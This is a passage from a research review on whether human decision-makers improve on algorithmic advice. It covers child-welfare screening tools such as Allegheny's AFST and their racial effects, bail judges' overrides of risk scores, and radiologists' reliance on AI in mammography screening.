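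The extra placements are also hard to judge. If supervisors removed children who were in danger, the score worked as intended. But the model predicts removal, so a score that leads to removals helps make its own predictions come true. Checking the model against the county's records later would therefore overstate its accuracy. Hospital records, like those in the Colorado trial, would be a better test of whether the extra placements protected children.

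### The trials and comparisons with smaller effects

Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman ran the Douglas County trial from which the recorded meetings came. *Better Together?* reports that they found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates. The trial could not show whether children fared better, partly because the pandemic disrupted it. Another difficulty was that it randomized by team and day instead of by family, so a family referred again on another day could get a different assignment. Most referrals involved families who had been reported before, and each new referral gave them another chance to have a score shown, so the control group came to resemble the group with scores over time.

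Haim and Vaithianathan studied another large western county, where an unplanned limitation of the case-management system meant it could display scores at morning meetings but not at afternoon ones. They compared how screening decisions in the two sessions changed when the county introduced the tool, using about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, each covering one person on one referral. This comparison assumes that, without the tool, morning and afternoon decisions would have changed in the same way.

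Teams that could see scores screened in fewer low-risk referrals and sent more of those they did screen in to a gentler type of assessment. Nothing changed for higher-risk referrals. The effects were small and mostly faded after the first months.

The effect may have faded because teams lost interest in the score, or because they learned from it. If the same people worked in both sessions and began to recognise low-risk families, their afternoon decisions would come to resemble their morning ones. The measured effect would then shrink even though the tool was influencing more decisions.

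Allegheny County did not randomize access to its tool. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) describes an evaluation based mainly on trends before and after the launch, and acknowledges that this is weaker than a trial. The department's full report, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), found that the tool and the policies introduced with it may have slightly reduced accuracy on one measure. Rittenhouse and colleagues, however, think changes in error rates suggest that children's welfare improved. Grimon and Mills consider the Allegheny results less clear on welfare than on racial gaps.

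| Study | Stage | Who decides | Default or advice | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills, Colorado | Screening | Team of about five | Advice | Hospital visits linked to maltreatment | Less harm; investigation rate unchanged |
| Baron and colleagues, Northampton County | Investigation | Supervisor | Advice | Services, foster care, later referrals | More services and placements at highest risk; fewer later referrals |
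| Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, Douglas County | Screening | Team | Advice | Decisions and discussion time | Some change in investigation rates; slightly shorter discussions |
| Haim and Vaithianathan, western county | Screening | Supervisor and up to three caseworkers | Advice | Decisions | Slightly fewer low-risk referrals screened in; effect faded |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues, Allegheny County | Screening | Supervisor, after a screener's recommendation | Default for the highest scores, with overrides | Decisions and error rates | Signs of better welfare, without a randomized trial |

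### Why the results differ

The studies may disagree less than they seem to. Grimon and Mills found the improvement in hospital records. If they had only compared investigation rates for high and low scores, they would have concluded that the tool did almost nothing. Haim and Vaithianathan estimated the tool's effect on decisions, so workers in the county they studied could have made the same kind of improvement without it appearing in the results.

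The Douglas County transcripts that Wildeman and three colleagues studied can also miss the score's influence, because a team that reads a family's history more carefully after seeing a score may never say why. The two cases in which a high score led a team to return to an earlier doubt show the kind of effect that Grimon and Mills inferred from the discussion notes.

The stage of the decision probably explains why supervisors in Northampton County responded to high scores when screening teams elsewhere did not. A hotline team has to decide whether today's allegation justifies a visit, and a forecast of removal within two years is of little help with that. During an investigation, supervisors choose how closely to watch a family and what help to give it, and the forecast is much more relevant. But the stage can't be the whole explanation, because Haim and Vaithianathan cite an analysis of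 121 counties that found no clear reduction in later maltreatment assessments from tools agencies used during investigations.

Defaults can't explain the differences between Colorado, Northampton, Douglas and the western county, because all four treated the score as advice. The number of people deciding might matter, because a supervisor working alone has nobody to argue against a high score, whereas someone on a team may know a reason to doubt it. Within the Colorado trial, the benefits seemed somewhat larger in bigger teams, but the differences could be due to chance, and the county did not assign team sizes at random.

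Most Colorado families stayed in their assigned group, but many Douglas County families did not, which would make any effect there look smaller. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills found no sign that control families fared worse on days when teams saw more scores, which might have happened if scored families had taken up investigators' time. The benefit was steady across the first three quarters of children to enter the sample and absent in the last quarter. The researchers think this is probably because they could follow the last group only briefly, but the pattern would look the same if the effect had faded, as it did in Haim and Vaithianathan's study.

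The main Colorado result only just passed the 5% significance threshold, so chance is a serious possible explanation. A second trial of the same tool could easily show a smaller benefit or none.

### Who ran the evaluations

Many of these studies have ties to the people who built the tools. Vaithianathan led development of the tool in the Colorado trial and wrote the study of the western county with Haim. She and Putnam-Hornstein also helped build Allegheny's tool and later evaluated it with Rittenhouse. Grimon and Mills did not build the tool they tested, but their trial belonged to a research programme that Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein lead, and the developers supplied the scores and ran the random assignment. Speaking to StateScoop about Northampton, Baron referred to "our model", which may mean he had some part in the tool as well as the trial.

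These ties don't seem to explain the pattern of results, because Vaithianathan's study with Haim reported some of the weakest effects. The Colorado trial also has safeguards. Grimon and Mills registered it in advance, took their main outcome from a hospital association, and published the developers' mistakes in detail. They also corrected a software error of their own, which had led an earlier version to report a highly significant combined reduction in health gaps between groups of children. The corrected test found no significant change (p = 0.36).

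## Do workers' overrides make screening fairer?

Black residents make up 13.5% of Allegheny County's population, but about half of the hotline's discretionary referrals involve a Black child. Asking whether overrides make screening fairer can mean comparing workers who use the tool with the tool deciding alone, or with workers before the tool existed. The answers can differ, because workers' decisions might be fairer than the tool's would be but no fairer than they were before the tool.

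### If the tool had decided alone

The best-known comparison of the tool alone with workers using it is a 2022 GroupLens paper, which reported that workers had cut the gap in screen-in rates between Black and white children from 20 percentage points to 9. The county then told the researchers that some of their data were unsuitable and sent new files. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) published the corrected figures in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. If the tool had decided alone between August 2016 and May 2018, the screen-in rate would have been 67.9% for Black children and 50.0% for white children, a gap of 17.9 points. When workers decided with the tool's help, the rates were 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

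The AFST has never made screening decisions alone, so the researchers assumed that it would screen in every child with a recomputed score of 15 or more and screen out the rest. They chose 15 because the tool labelled scores of 15 or more as high risk, and because this cutoff would have led to about as many investigations as the workers' decisions did.

The rule is artificial because it counts a worker who investigated a case that scored 12 as disagreeing with advice that the tool never gave. The tool labelled scores of 10 to 14 as medium risk, which the researchers interpret as no recommendation. Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom helped build the AFST, call the exercise "purely theoretical" because the county never meant the tool to work without supervision. Critics such as Virginia Eubanks and the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform still feared that the county might one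 day automate screening to save money, and the comparison is useful because it estimates what families would lose if it did.

The correction also undermined one reason for the cutoff. In the new data, the tool alone would have investigated about 59% of Black and white children combined, compared with 47% for the workers. Investigating more families could by itself widen the gap between Black and white children. But the tool's gap would have been larger than the workers' even with far fewer investigations. If the tool had screened in only the children who merited a mandatory flag, it would have investigated 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children, a gap of 11.7 points.

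De-Arteaga and colleagues made a better comparison in their 2022 reanalysis of the software fault by setting the tool to screen in the same number of referrals as the workers did. The tool would have screened in 66% of referrals with a Black child and 51% of the others, while workers screened in 62% and 53%.

### The accuracy ranking that reversed

The original paper had also found the tool more accurate than the workers. The researchers counted a screen-in as correct if the agency removed the child within two years or someone referred the child again within two months. They counted a screen-out as correct if neither happened. By this standard, the tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children and the workers were right for 46.5%. With the new data, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the workers. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data can show which is more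 accurate.

The county's staff warned that the identification numbers in the old files contained errors, and they recommended a different way to exclude families with open cases. With these changes, the number of child records fell from 51,750 to 35,697. The workers' screen-in rates dropped by about ten percentage points for both races, while the tool's hypothetical rates fell much less.

That difference probably explains the reversal. In the corrected data, following the tool alone would have meant investigating roughly 12 more of every 100 children than the workers did. The tool's accuracy was two points lower, so about five of those 12 extra investigations must have counted as correct and seven as mistakes. The tool therefore still flagged more of the children with the outcomes it was built to predict, and it would be the better choice for anyone who considers a missed case more than 1.4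 times as bad as a needless investigation.

Even this may make the tool look better than it is. When the tool would have screened a child in but the worker didn't, the child may be referred again precisely because nobody visited. The workers also weren't trying to predict removals or repeat calls. Stapleton and colleagues compare judging them on those outcomes to scoring a player at "a game they are not actually playing".

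### Less weight on the score

It would be natural to conclude that workers narrowed the gap by overriding the tool in favour of Black families. The figures in the original paper seem to say so. Workers screened out 22.3% of all Black children against the tool-alone rule, compared with 17.6% of all white children. But the tool would have screened in many more Black children to begin with. Recalculating the shares within each group gives a different picture:

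| | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Tool would screen in, workers screened out | 31% | 35% |
| Tool would screen out, workers screened in | 45% | 40% |

When the tool would have made the same decision, workers were therefore slightly more likely to investigate a Black child. These percentages come from the uncorrected data, and Black children on either side of the cutoff may have had higher scores than white children on the same side. However, finer comparisons show the same pattern. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that before the launch, workers were about six points more likely to screen in referrals with a Black child than other referrals with the same score. In the reanalysis by De-Arteaga and colleagues, the odds of being screened in were about 50% higher for Black children at any given score, both before and after the launch.

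The racial gap in investigations shrank because workers also considered the allegation, the caller and the family's circumstances, and so gave the score less weight. Black children had higher scores on average, so a rule based only on the score carried that full difference into decisions about whom to investigate.

Random overrides would also narrow the gap. In the original data, workers disagreed with the tool-alone rule for about 36% of children. If they had overridden the rule for a random 36% instead, the gap would have fallen from 20 points to about 6, lower than the 9 points the workers achieved. A narrower gap is therefore poor evidence of good judgment without other evidence that the overrides were sensible, such as the results of investigations during the software fault.

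The workers' accounts fit this explanation. One supervisor told the GroupLens researchers that the smaller gap was "not the intention, just the outcome". Four caseworkers and three supervisors said they did not base decisions on race, although laws against discrimination give them a reason to say so. Five caseworkers did try to allow for bias in who gets reported. One was reviewing a report about a 15-year-old boy who had not seen a dentist in five years and needed nine root canals. The caseworker believed the dentist had never reported the family because the boy was white.

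Overrides can also widen a gap. Suppose the tool flags 100 Black families and 100 white families with identical histories, and supervisors close the cases of 20 Black families and 30 white families. That leaves 80 Black families and 70 white families facing an investigation. Some bail judges have produced this kind of pattern by overriding lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants. In Allegheny, workers narrowed the gap by relying less on the score, and this outweighed the effect of their uneven overrides. It might not do so in a county where the two groups had similar scores.

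### Before and after the tool

None of this shows that introducing the AFST made screening fairer. To test that, Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 discretionary referrals from January 2010 to September 2019. They compared how the screen-in rates for the two groups changed after the launch:

- change in gap = (*B*₁ − *B*₀) − (*W*₁ − *W*₀)

Before the launch, the gap in screen-in rates between referrals with at least one Black child and referrals with white children and no Black children was 10.9 points. It fell by 3.3 points after the launch. Among referrals with the same score and similar allegations, the gap was 6.4 points and fell by 3.1. Anything that affected both groups' rates equally, such as a shortage of investigators, would not change the gap.

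The gap in removals within three months also fell by 1.7 points, or about half. As a comparison group, the researchers used referrals that the county must investigate by law, since the tool could not have affected decisions about them. The result is significant only at the 10% level. Investigators never see the score, so if the tool caused the change, it did so by changing which families the hotline sent them.

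The gap narrowed mostly among referrals with scores of 18 to 20, where it fell from about 9 points to about 3. The overall gap widened again in later years, but the reduction among high scorers lasted. Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute the reduction to the default of screening in the highest-risk referrals unless a supervisor objects. The error rates they report suggest that the default worked partly by screening in high-risk white families whom workers had previously missed, rather than by screening in fewer Black families. If so, the gap narrowed most where the county had made overriding hardest.

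The software fault complicates that explanation. It hid most of the flags until at least the end of 2017, yet the gap fell sharply in the year of the launch. Rittenhouse and colleagues say the fault affected only a small fraction of referrals, but most of the scores shown were wrong. Many of those scores were still high, so perhaps they contributed to the fall that Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute to the default.

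Other researchers found little or no change over shorter periods:

| Study | Before the launch | After the launch | What counts as one case | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | January 2010 to July 2016 | August 2016 to September 2019 | A referral | 10.9 points | 7.6 points |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | January 2015 to July 2016 | August 2016 to December 2017 | A referral | 9 points | 9 points |
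| Stapleton and colleagues | January 2015 to July 2016 | August 2016 to May 2018 | A child on a referral | 7.8 points | 7.1 points |

The choice of starting date may explain part of the disagreement. If the gap was already narrowing before 2015, using a baseline that starts in 2010 would attribute the older trend to the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues found no consistent earlier trend, and the gap still narrowed when they compared 2016 with 2015 alone.

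The studies also used different samples. De-Arteaga and colleagues left out post-launch referrals that had no score, and compared Black children with all other children, not only white children. Stapleton and colleagues counted each child separately, which gives large families more influence on the result.

The null result is also imprecise. De-Arteaga and colleagues' main regression estimate of the change in the gap was −0.035 on the log-odds scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.455 to 0.385. A fall of 3.3 points, or about −0.13 on that scale, is well inside the interval. For referrals that merited a flag, their estimate was in the direction of a narrower gap, as Rittenhouse and colleagues found, but it could easily be due to chance.

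The tool probably did not widen the racial gap in Allegheny, and the gap may have narrowed by a few points. The evidence that the tool caused any narrowing is weaker, because the county did not randomize access to it and changed the screeners' duties at the same time.

The evidence on income is more limited. De-Arteaga and colleagues had no data on individual families' incomes, so they compared neighbourhoods where at least 20% of families were poor with the rest. Before the launch, workers screened in 66% of referrals from the poorer neighbourhoods and 61% of the others. Afterwards, the rates were 58% and 57%, whereas the tool alone would have screened in 65% and 54%. The gap fell from five points to one, but the researchers found no significant change after adjusting for scores, allegations and other factors.

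### Low-scoring Black children in Colorado

The randomized trial in *Better Together?* avoids the problem of before-and-after comparisons, but only 170 of its 4,681 children were Black. When teams could not see scores, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores. When teams could see the scores, they investigated the two groups at similar rates.

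Some of the groups behind these figures may contain as few as 23 children, so a handful of families could shift the result by many points. Across all Black children in the trial, showing workers the score reduced investigations by an estimated 13 points, but this estimate is also imprecise. Grimon and Mills found no sign that the low-scoring Black children came to more harm, though with so few children they could have missed a real increase.

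The direction of the change makes sense, because a low score gives a team reason to question its own alarm about a family, and the county imposed no default that could account for it. The workers used the advice to correct their own judgment, which is the reverse of an override.

Grimon and Mills found no gap in investigation rates by ethnicity, sex or family income in the control group, where scores were hidden. Their simulations suggest that the algorithm alone would have investigated Hispanic and low-income children disproportionately. Low-income children (those whose families received food stamps) did suffer more harm than other children in the control group. That difference appeared to shrink when teams could see the score, but the change was not statistically significant.

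### Equal rates or equal mistakes?

All these comparisons treat equal investigation rates, or "statistical parity", as the ideal, but that is only one idea of fairness. An investigation can help a family as well as distress it, and if one group of children is in more danger, equal rates would leave more of them unprotected. Another idea, "equalized odds", requires a tool to be equally good at identifying high-risk and low-risk cases in each group, and a third, "unawareness", requires it to ignore race.

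In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), Cheng, Bullock and colleagues asked 12 parents and social workers about these ideas as applied to a tool like the AFST. The participants slightly preferred equalized odds, but they seldom agreed about who should be treated alike when they compared individual families.

The error counts from Rittenhouse and colleagues allow a rough check by that standard. Out of every 100 referrals with a Black child, workers closed about 3.0 that were followed by a removal within six months before the launch, and 2.7 after it. For white children, the figure fell from 1.5 to 1.2. Investigations that did not lead to foster care fell from 42.8 to 41.2 per 100 referrals for Black children, and from 37.0 to 35.6 for white children. Both groups seem to have gained, but the differences between them barely changed. Someone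 who cares most about equal mistakes would therefore see less progress than someone who looks at investigation rates.

These counts rely on removals, which are an imperfect measure of the danger children face at home. Rittenhouse and colleagues also estimated the racial gap among children with the same potential for future maltreatment, which they measured by foster placement within six months if the child stayed at home. That gap fell from about 9 or 10 points to 6 or 7. But if the agency is quicker to remove Black children from similar homes, removals will exaggerate the danger those children were in and make some of the remaining gap look justified.

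### The dispute over the tool's design

The argument about fairness matters well beyond Pittsburgh. A 2021 American Civil Liberties Union survey, cited by Saxena and Guha, found that 26 states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare. Much of the criticism of the AFST concerns choices its designers made before any worker saw a score.

One of those choices was to build the model from public records, which cover families that rely on county services but may contain nothing about a family with private insurance and a private therapist. Eubanks argued that this biases the tool against poor people, and six of the nine caseworkers in the GroupLens study said it scored families too high when they had a lot of contact with public systems. In one case, a family had used public behavioural health services more than 50 times. The caseworker predicted a high score, and the tool returned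 a 20. The caseworker still wanted to close the referral, because the child was already in custody and a home visit would achieve nothing.

The county replied that receiving benefits often lowered a family's score, and it has since removed benefits records from the model. This answers the charge that the model penalised people for claiming benefits, but does not fully answer the broader charge that it penalised poor families. One supervisor pointed out that poor families may also have more of the other records that raise a score.

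The choice of what to predict is open to a similar objection. If neighbours and teachers report Black families more readily, and the agency removes their children more readily, a model that predicts calls and removals will learn those patterns. The developers dropped repeat calls from the model partly for this reason. They defend predicting removals by pointing to hospital records, which show more injuries among children with higher scores. This is good evidence that the score reflects real danger, but it doesn't show that the same score means the same danger for Black and white children.

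Each referral gets the score of its highest-scoring child, so referrals with more children tend to score higher. If every child had an independent 15% chance of scoring 18 or more, a referral with three children would have a 39% chance of reaching that level. The real effect is smaller because siblings usually have similar scores, but it may still contribute to the racial gap, since referrals with Black children tend to involve more children. The rule is defensible, though, because workers decide on the whole referral and one child in serious danger is reason enough to visit.

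The county defends the tool on the grounds that people make the decisions and the tool helps them make better ones. Its officials have promised never to automate screening and have said that it might be unethical not to use such an accurate tool. Dare and Gambrill's ethical analysis of the AFST makes the same argument from accuracy. The reversed ranking weakens that argument, because whether the tool did better than the workers depended on which data files the researchers used.

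Some critics object to the question of fairness itself. The GroupLens paper cites Abdurahman, who argues that asking whether the AFST produces fair outcomes ignores the structural problems behind them. Saxena and Guha likewise cite research that treats the child-welfare system itself as a source of risk to families, through constant surveillance and arbitrary decisions. Override data can't resolve this objection, because screening could treat families evenly and still lead to too many investigations. Rittenhouse and colleagues address only the narrower question of a tool's fairness, arguing that agencies should compare the tool with the biased human decisions it would influence and that equity concerns should not automatically rule it out.

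### Disabled parents and the federal inquiry

Parents with disabilities have particular reason to worry about public records. The first version of the AFST used records of public behavioural health care, so a mother treated for depression through the county could have a record that an untreated or privately treated mother would not. Leaving disability out of the model, as the developers did in Colorado, does not remove the problem if other records indirectly reveal a parent's disability.

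The developers respond that the score uses only information that screeners could already look up, and that a supervisor can always override it. A worker who knows that the mother's treatment is going well can discount a high score. But the AFST does not show which records raised the score, so the worker may not realise that the treatment contributed to it. The studies of racial and income gaps do not compare disabled parents with others, so it is unclear whether overrides protect disabled parents or add to their disadvantage.

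The Justice Department reportedly scrutinized the county in 2023 because of concerns about disabled parents. It is unclear whether the inquiry led to any finding.

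## Do judges, doctors, recruiters and benefit officials catch wrong advice?

Hotline staff rarely find out whether an override was right. Bail decisions are easier to check because courts soon learn whether a released defendant has missed a hearing or committed a new offence. In one large American city, most judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than the algorithm would have alone. In experiments, radiologists and people choosing between job applicants have often followed bad advice. But a Swedish screening programme found more cancers with AI than without it, so results depend a lot on the task and on how people and software share the work.

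### Bail judges against an algorithm

A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies 62 judges in a mid-Atlantic city who handled 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. Their narrow legal task was to release most defendants while preventing missed court dates and new arrests. The researchers call either outcome misconduct.

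Before each hearing, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of a missed court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. A 6 for new arrests produced a recommendation to detain, which was made in about 16% of cases. The report also contained information the algorithm did not use, such as a detailed description of the charge, whether the defendant was homeless, and any concerns the pretrial officer had. Judges generally decided from this report before speaking to anyone, and the hearing usually took less than five minutes.

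The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detain, which shows that the judges did pay attention to the advice.

Comparing misconduct rates directly would be unfair, since a strict judge can keep misconduct low by releasing few people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

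- effect of the judge's discretion = *J* − *A*

*J* is the misconduct rate among the people the judge released. *A* is what that rate would have been if the algorithm had released the same number of people, starting with the lowest scores. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants and 14 of those 80 commit misconduct. If only 11 of the 80 lowest-scoring defendants would have done so, the judge's choices led to three more cases of misconduct than the algorithm's would have, with the same number of people released.

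Nobody knows what the low-scoring defendants whom judges detained would have done if released (the selective labels problem). Without assumptions about what they would have done, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

The researchers narrowed this down by using the court's rota, which assigned judges to similar defendants more or less at random. For all defendants below a given score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people released. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone in the group had been released. Repeating this for different cutoffs gave a value of *A* for every judge.

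By this method, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Their discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% would have done better by choosing at random whom to release, so they did worse than Tom, who overrode advice at random in the earlier example.

The comparison with random choice is the weaker of the two findings. Its standard error is 14 percentage points, and it depends heavily on the extended line. That line implies that 14.7% of defendants would have committed misconduct if the court had released everyone, compared with the 15.9% observed among the 83% it did release. Both figures can be right only if about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, which would mean that the judges as a group were detaining the safer people. That is possible, but an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% would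 change the 9% by about six points.

The comparison with the algorithm is more robust. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they drew the line differently. When they extended it only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate and allowed for the best and worst possible behaviour by the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The result also held when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones, so the judges were probably not trading one kind of misconduct for another. A more sophisticated algorithm would have beaten 95% of the judges.

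### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. This was not just luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too.

Judges in the better group overrode the advice about as often as the other judges, for defendants with similar scores and criminal records, so adherence rates would not have distinguished the two groups. Neither would a judge's experience, sex, race, political party or law degree. The only characteristic that did was a past career in the police. Judges with that background were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, though this estimate is rough because there were only 62 judges.

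The groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. The weaker judges were less likely than the better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or about whom the pretrial officer had raised concerns, although both facts did predict misconduct. In a survey about how they decided whether to demand money bail, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford.

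Weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic cases. Angelova and colleagues studied how judges ruled after hearing the case of someone accused of a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Such a case gives almost no information about the next defendant, and a different judge had usually released the accused. Yet over the following four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate barely changed.

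Part of the better judges' advantage may have come from the conditions they set for release rather than from better prediction. They were 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision before trial and 9 points more likely to set conditions about drugs or alcohol. If supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, these judges would have had better results even if they had released the same people as their colleagues. The researchers see these conditions as a sign that the judges understood defendants' needs. That may be true, but understanding needs is a different skill from knowing when a risk score is wrong.

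### Does a judge decide better with the advice than without it?

A judge who sees an algorithm's advice might make worse decisions than the algorithm but better ones than they would without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, tested this with a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge chose between cash bail, which a defendant must pay to leave jail, and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. In a random half of cases, the judge saw the results and recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool that uses age and criminal history.

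The trial could measure the effect on mistakes even though nobody knows what people given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Randomization makes the number of people who would offend about the same in both groups. If fewer people offend after getting a signature bond in one group, the judge must have given cash bail to more of the people who would have offended. For two groups of equal size:

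- change in mistakes = change in number given cash bail + 2 × change in number who offend after a signature bond

Suppose a judge sees the advice for one group of 1,000 defendants but not for another, and gives cash bail to 250 people in each group. If 180 people offend after a signature bond without the advice and 170 with it, the advice prevented 20 mistakes: ten wrongly lenient decisions and ten wrongly strict ones.

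In the 1,891 cases analysed, the advice made no significant difference to the judge's mistakes. It did affect decisions. The counts in Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), an earlier version of the paper, show how:

| | Judge did not see the advice | Judge saw the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail when the tool recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
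| Cash bail overall | 25% | 26% |
| Agreement with the tool | 70% | 76% |

The judge agreed with the tool in 70% of cases without seeing its advice, so most of the agreement in cases where the judge did see it would have happened anyway. Seeing the advice led the judge to switch some people from cash bail to a signature bond, and about as many from a signature bond to cash bail. These changes seem to have introduced as many mistakes as they corrected. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no sign that the judge had become better at overriding the tool in the right cases.

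The tool alone would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it than the judge did. The Dane County tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, and the judge imposed it in about 25%. A tool can rank defendants well and still give bad advice if its cutoff is too low. This may explain why the result differs from that of Angelova and colleagues, whose algorithm did better than nearly every judge. They gave the algorithm each judge's own release rate, while the Dane County trial tested the recommendations as written. Dane County might have done better with the same scores and a more lenient cutoff.

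Whether the judge alone or the tool alone is better also depends on how one weighs different mistakes. For new arrests, the judge alone was clearly better if a needless cash bail is considered at least 1.8 times as bad as a signature bond that ends in an arrest. Below that ratio, the data were inconclusive. The analysis covers only about 40% of the cases in the trial, so the full data might show an effect that this sample was too small to detect.

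### Advice as cover

Advice can change a decision without giving the judge new information. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a Kentucky law that took effect in June 2011. Judges could already see whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high. The law left those predictions unchanged but added a recommendation not to demand money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants.

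Decisions without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points for these defendants, from a base of 31%, compared with high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, so some of this rise may have come from judges who had previously ignored them. Albright estimated that judges had been using the levels in about 80% of cases before the law. Even after accounting for the other cases, the recommendation itself made lenient decisions 30 to 40% more common among defendants just below the high-risk cutoff.

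Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, a judge who followed official advice can share responsibility with whoever wrote it. The Allegheny workers who followed high scores against their own judgment described a similar pressure. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) provide some support in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*. They found that just before an election, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

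The protection helped white defendants more than Black defendants. In Albright (2024), an earlier version of the Kentucky paper, the recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, judges treated the two groups similarly at the same risk score. Afterwards, low-risk and moderate-risk white defendants were about 10 points more likely than their Black counterparts to avoid money bail.

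Most of the gap came from differences between judges, rather than from individual judges following the advice for white defendants and overriding it for Black ones. Judges in counties with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, whatever the defendant's race. Once Albright allowed each judge to have a different response, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. A court that looked for bias only within each judge's decisions would therefore have missed most of the gap.

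Albright did not measure whether the overrides were right. A judge who kept demanding money bail may have known something about local defendants, or may just have been used to demanding it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) criticizes such overrides in general, citing several American jurisdictions where judges often rejected advice to release people and so raised detention rates. But the Dane County judge was more lenient than the tool, and *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that a sentencing tool in Virginia would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it. Judges avoided some of that harm by departing from its advice.

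### Radiologists who saw wrong readings

Wrong advice ought to be easier for a radiologist to catch than for a judge, because what the radiologist is looking for is usually already in the patient's body. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, and showed them a suggested rating for each that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

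Radiologists of all experience levels gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the software's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only about 20% of the time, and the most experienced about 45%. This is much clearer evidence of over-reliance than the hotlines provide, because the researchers knew the right answer and the radiologists could see the image themselves.

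The danger in a clinic may be smaller than the experiment suggests. The radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, their decisions affected no real patients, and a clinic would probably soon stop using a system that was wrong in 30% of cases. But people who rarely see a mistake may be less prepared to catch one.

Radiologists can also give good advice too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists an AI's estimates of the chance that chest X-rays showed various diseases. The AI was more accurate than most of the participants, yet seeing its estimates did not improve their diagnoses on average. Angelova and colleagues note that the estimates helped only when the radiologists also had information about the patient's background.

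Agarwal and colleagues traced the problem to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's estimate less weight than its accuracy deserved. They also treated it as an independent second opinion, although it came from the same image they had examined. A shadow on an X-ray can mislead both the radiologist and the AI, so a radiologist who treats their agreement as independent confirmation will become too confident. A radiologist can therefore rely on the AI too little in one case and too much in the next. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless someone can correct these mistakes, hospitals would usually do better to assign each case to either a radiologist or the AI than to both.

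Doctors have similar problems with other medical advice. Angelova and colleagues cite work by Abaluck and others on guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Most departures from the guidelines were not justified by how much the patient would benefit, and many doctors chose no better than at random. They also cite Finkelstein and colleagues, who found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other patients. This may be because doctors know when a guideline doesn't fit, but they could also be overconfident.

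### How Sweden divided the work

The strongest evidence for AI in screening comes from a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues reported in January 2026. Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read every mammogram without it, and did not produce more false alarms.

In this trial, the AI first gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist still read each mammogram with a lower score, and two read each of those with the highest scores. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images. The AI was therefore used mainly to select the mammograms where a second reader would be most useful, rather than simply to give radiologists a suggestion to accept or reject. Interim results showed a 44% fall in the amount of reading.

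This arrangement limits the harm from some wrong advice. If the AI gives a cancer a low score, one radiologist still reads the images, rather than two. If it gives a healthy woman a high score, two radiologists can disagree with it. But the single reader may be less careful after learning that the score is low. The trial's overall results suggest that any such effect was smaller than the benefits, but they don't show how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes.

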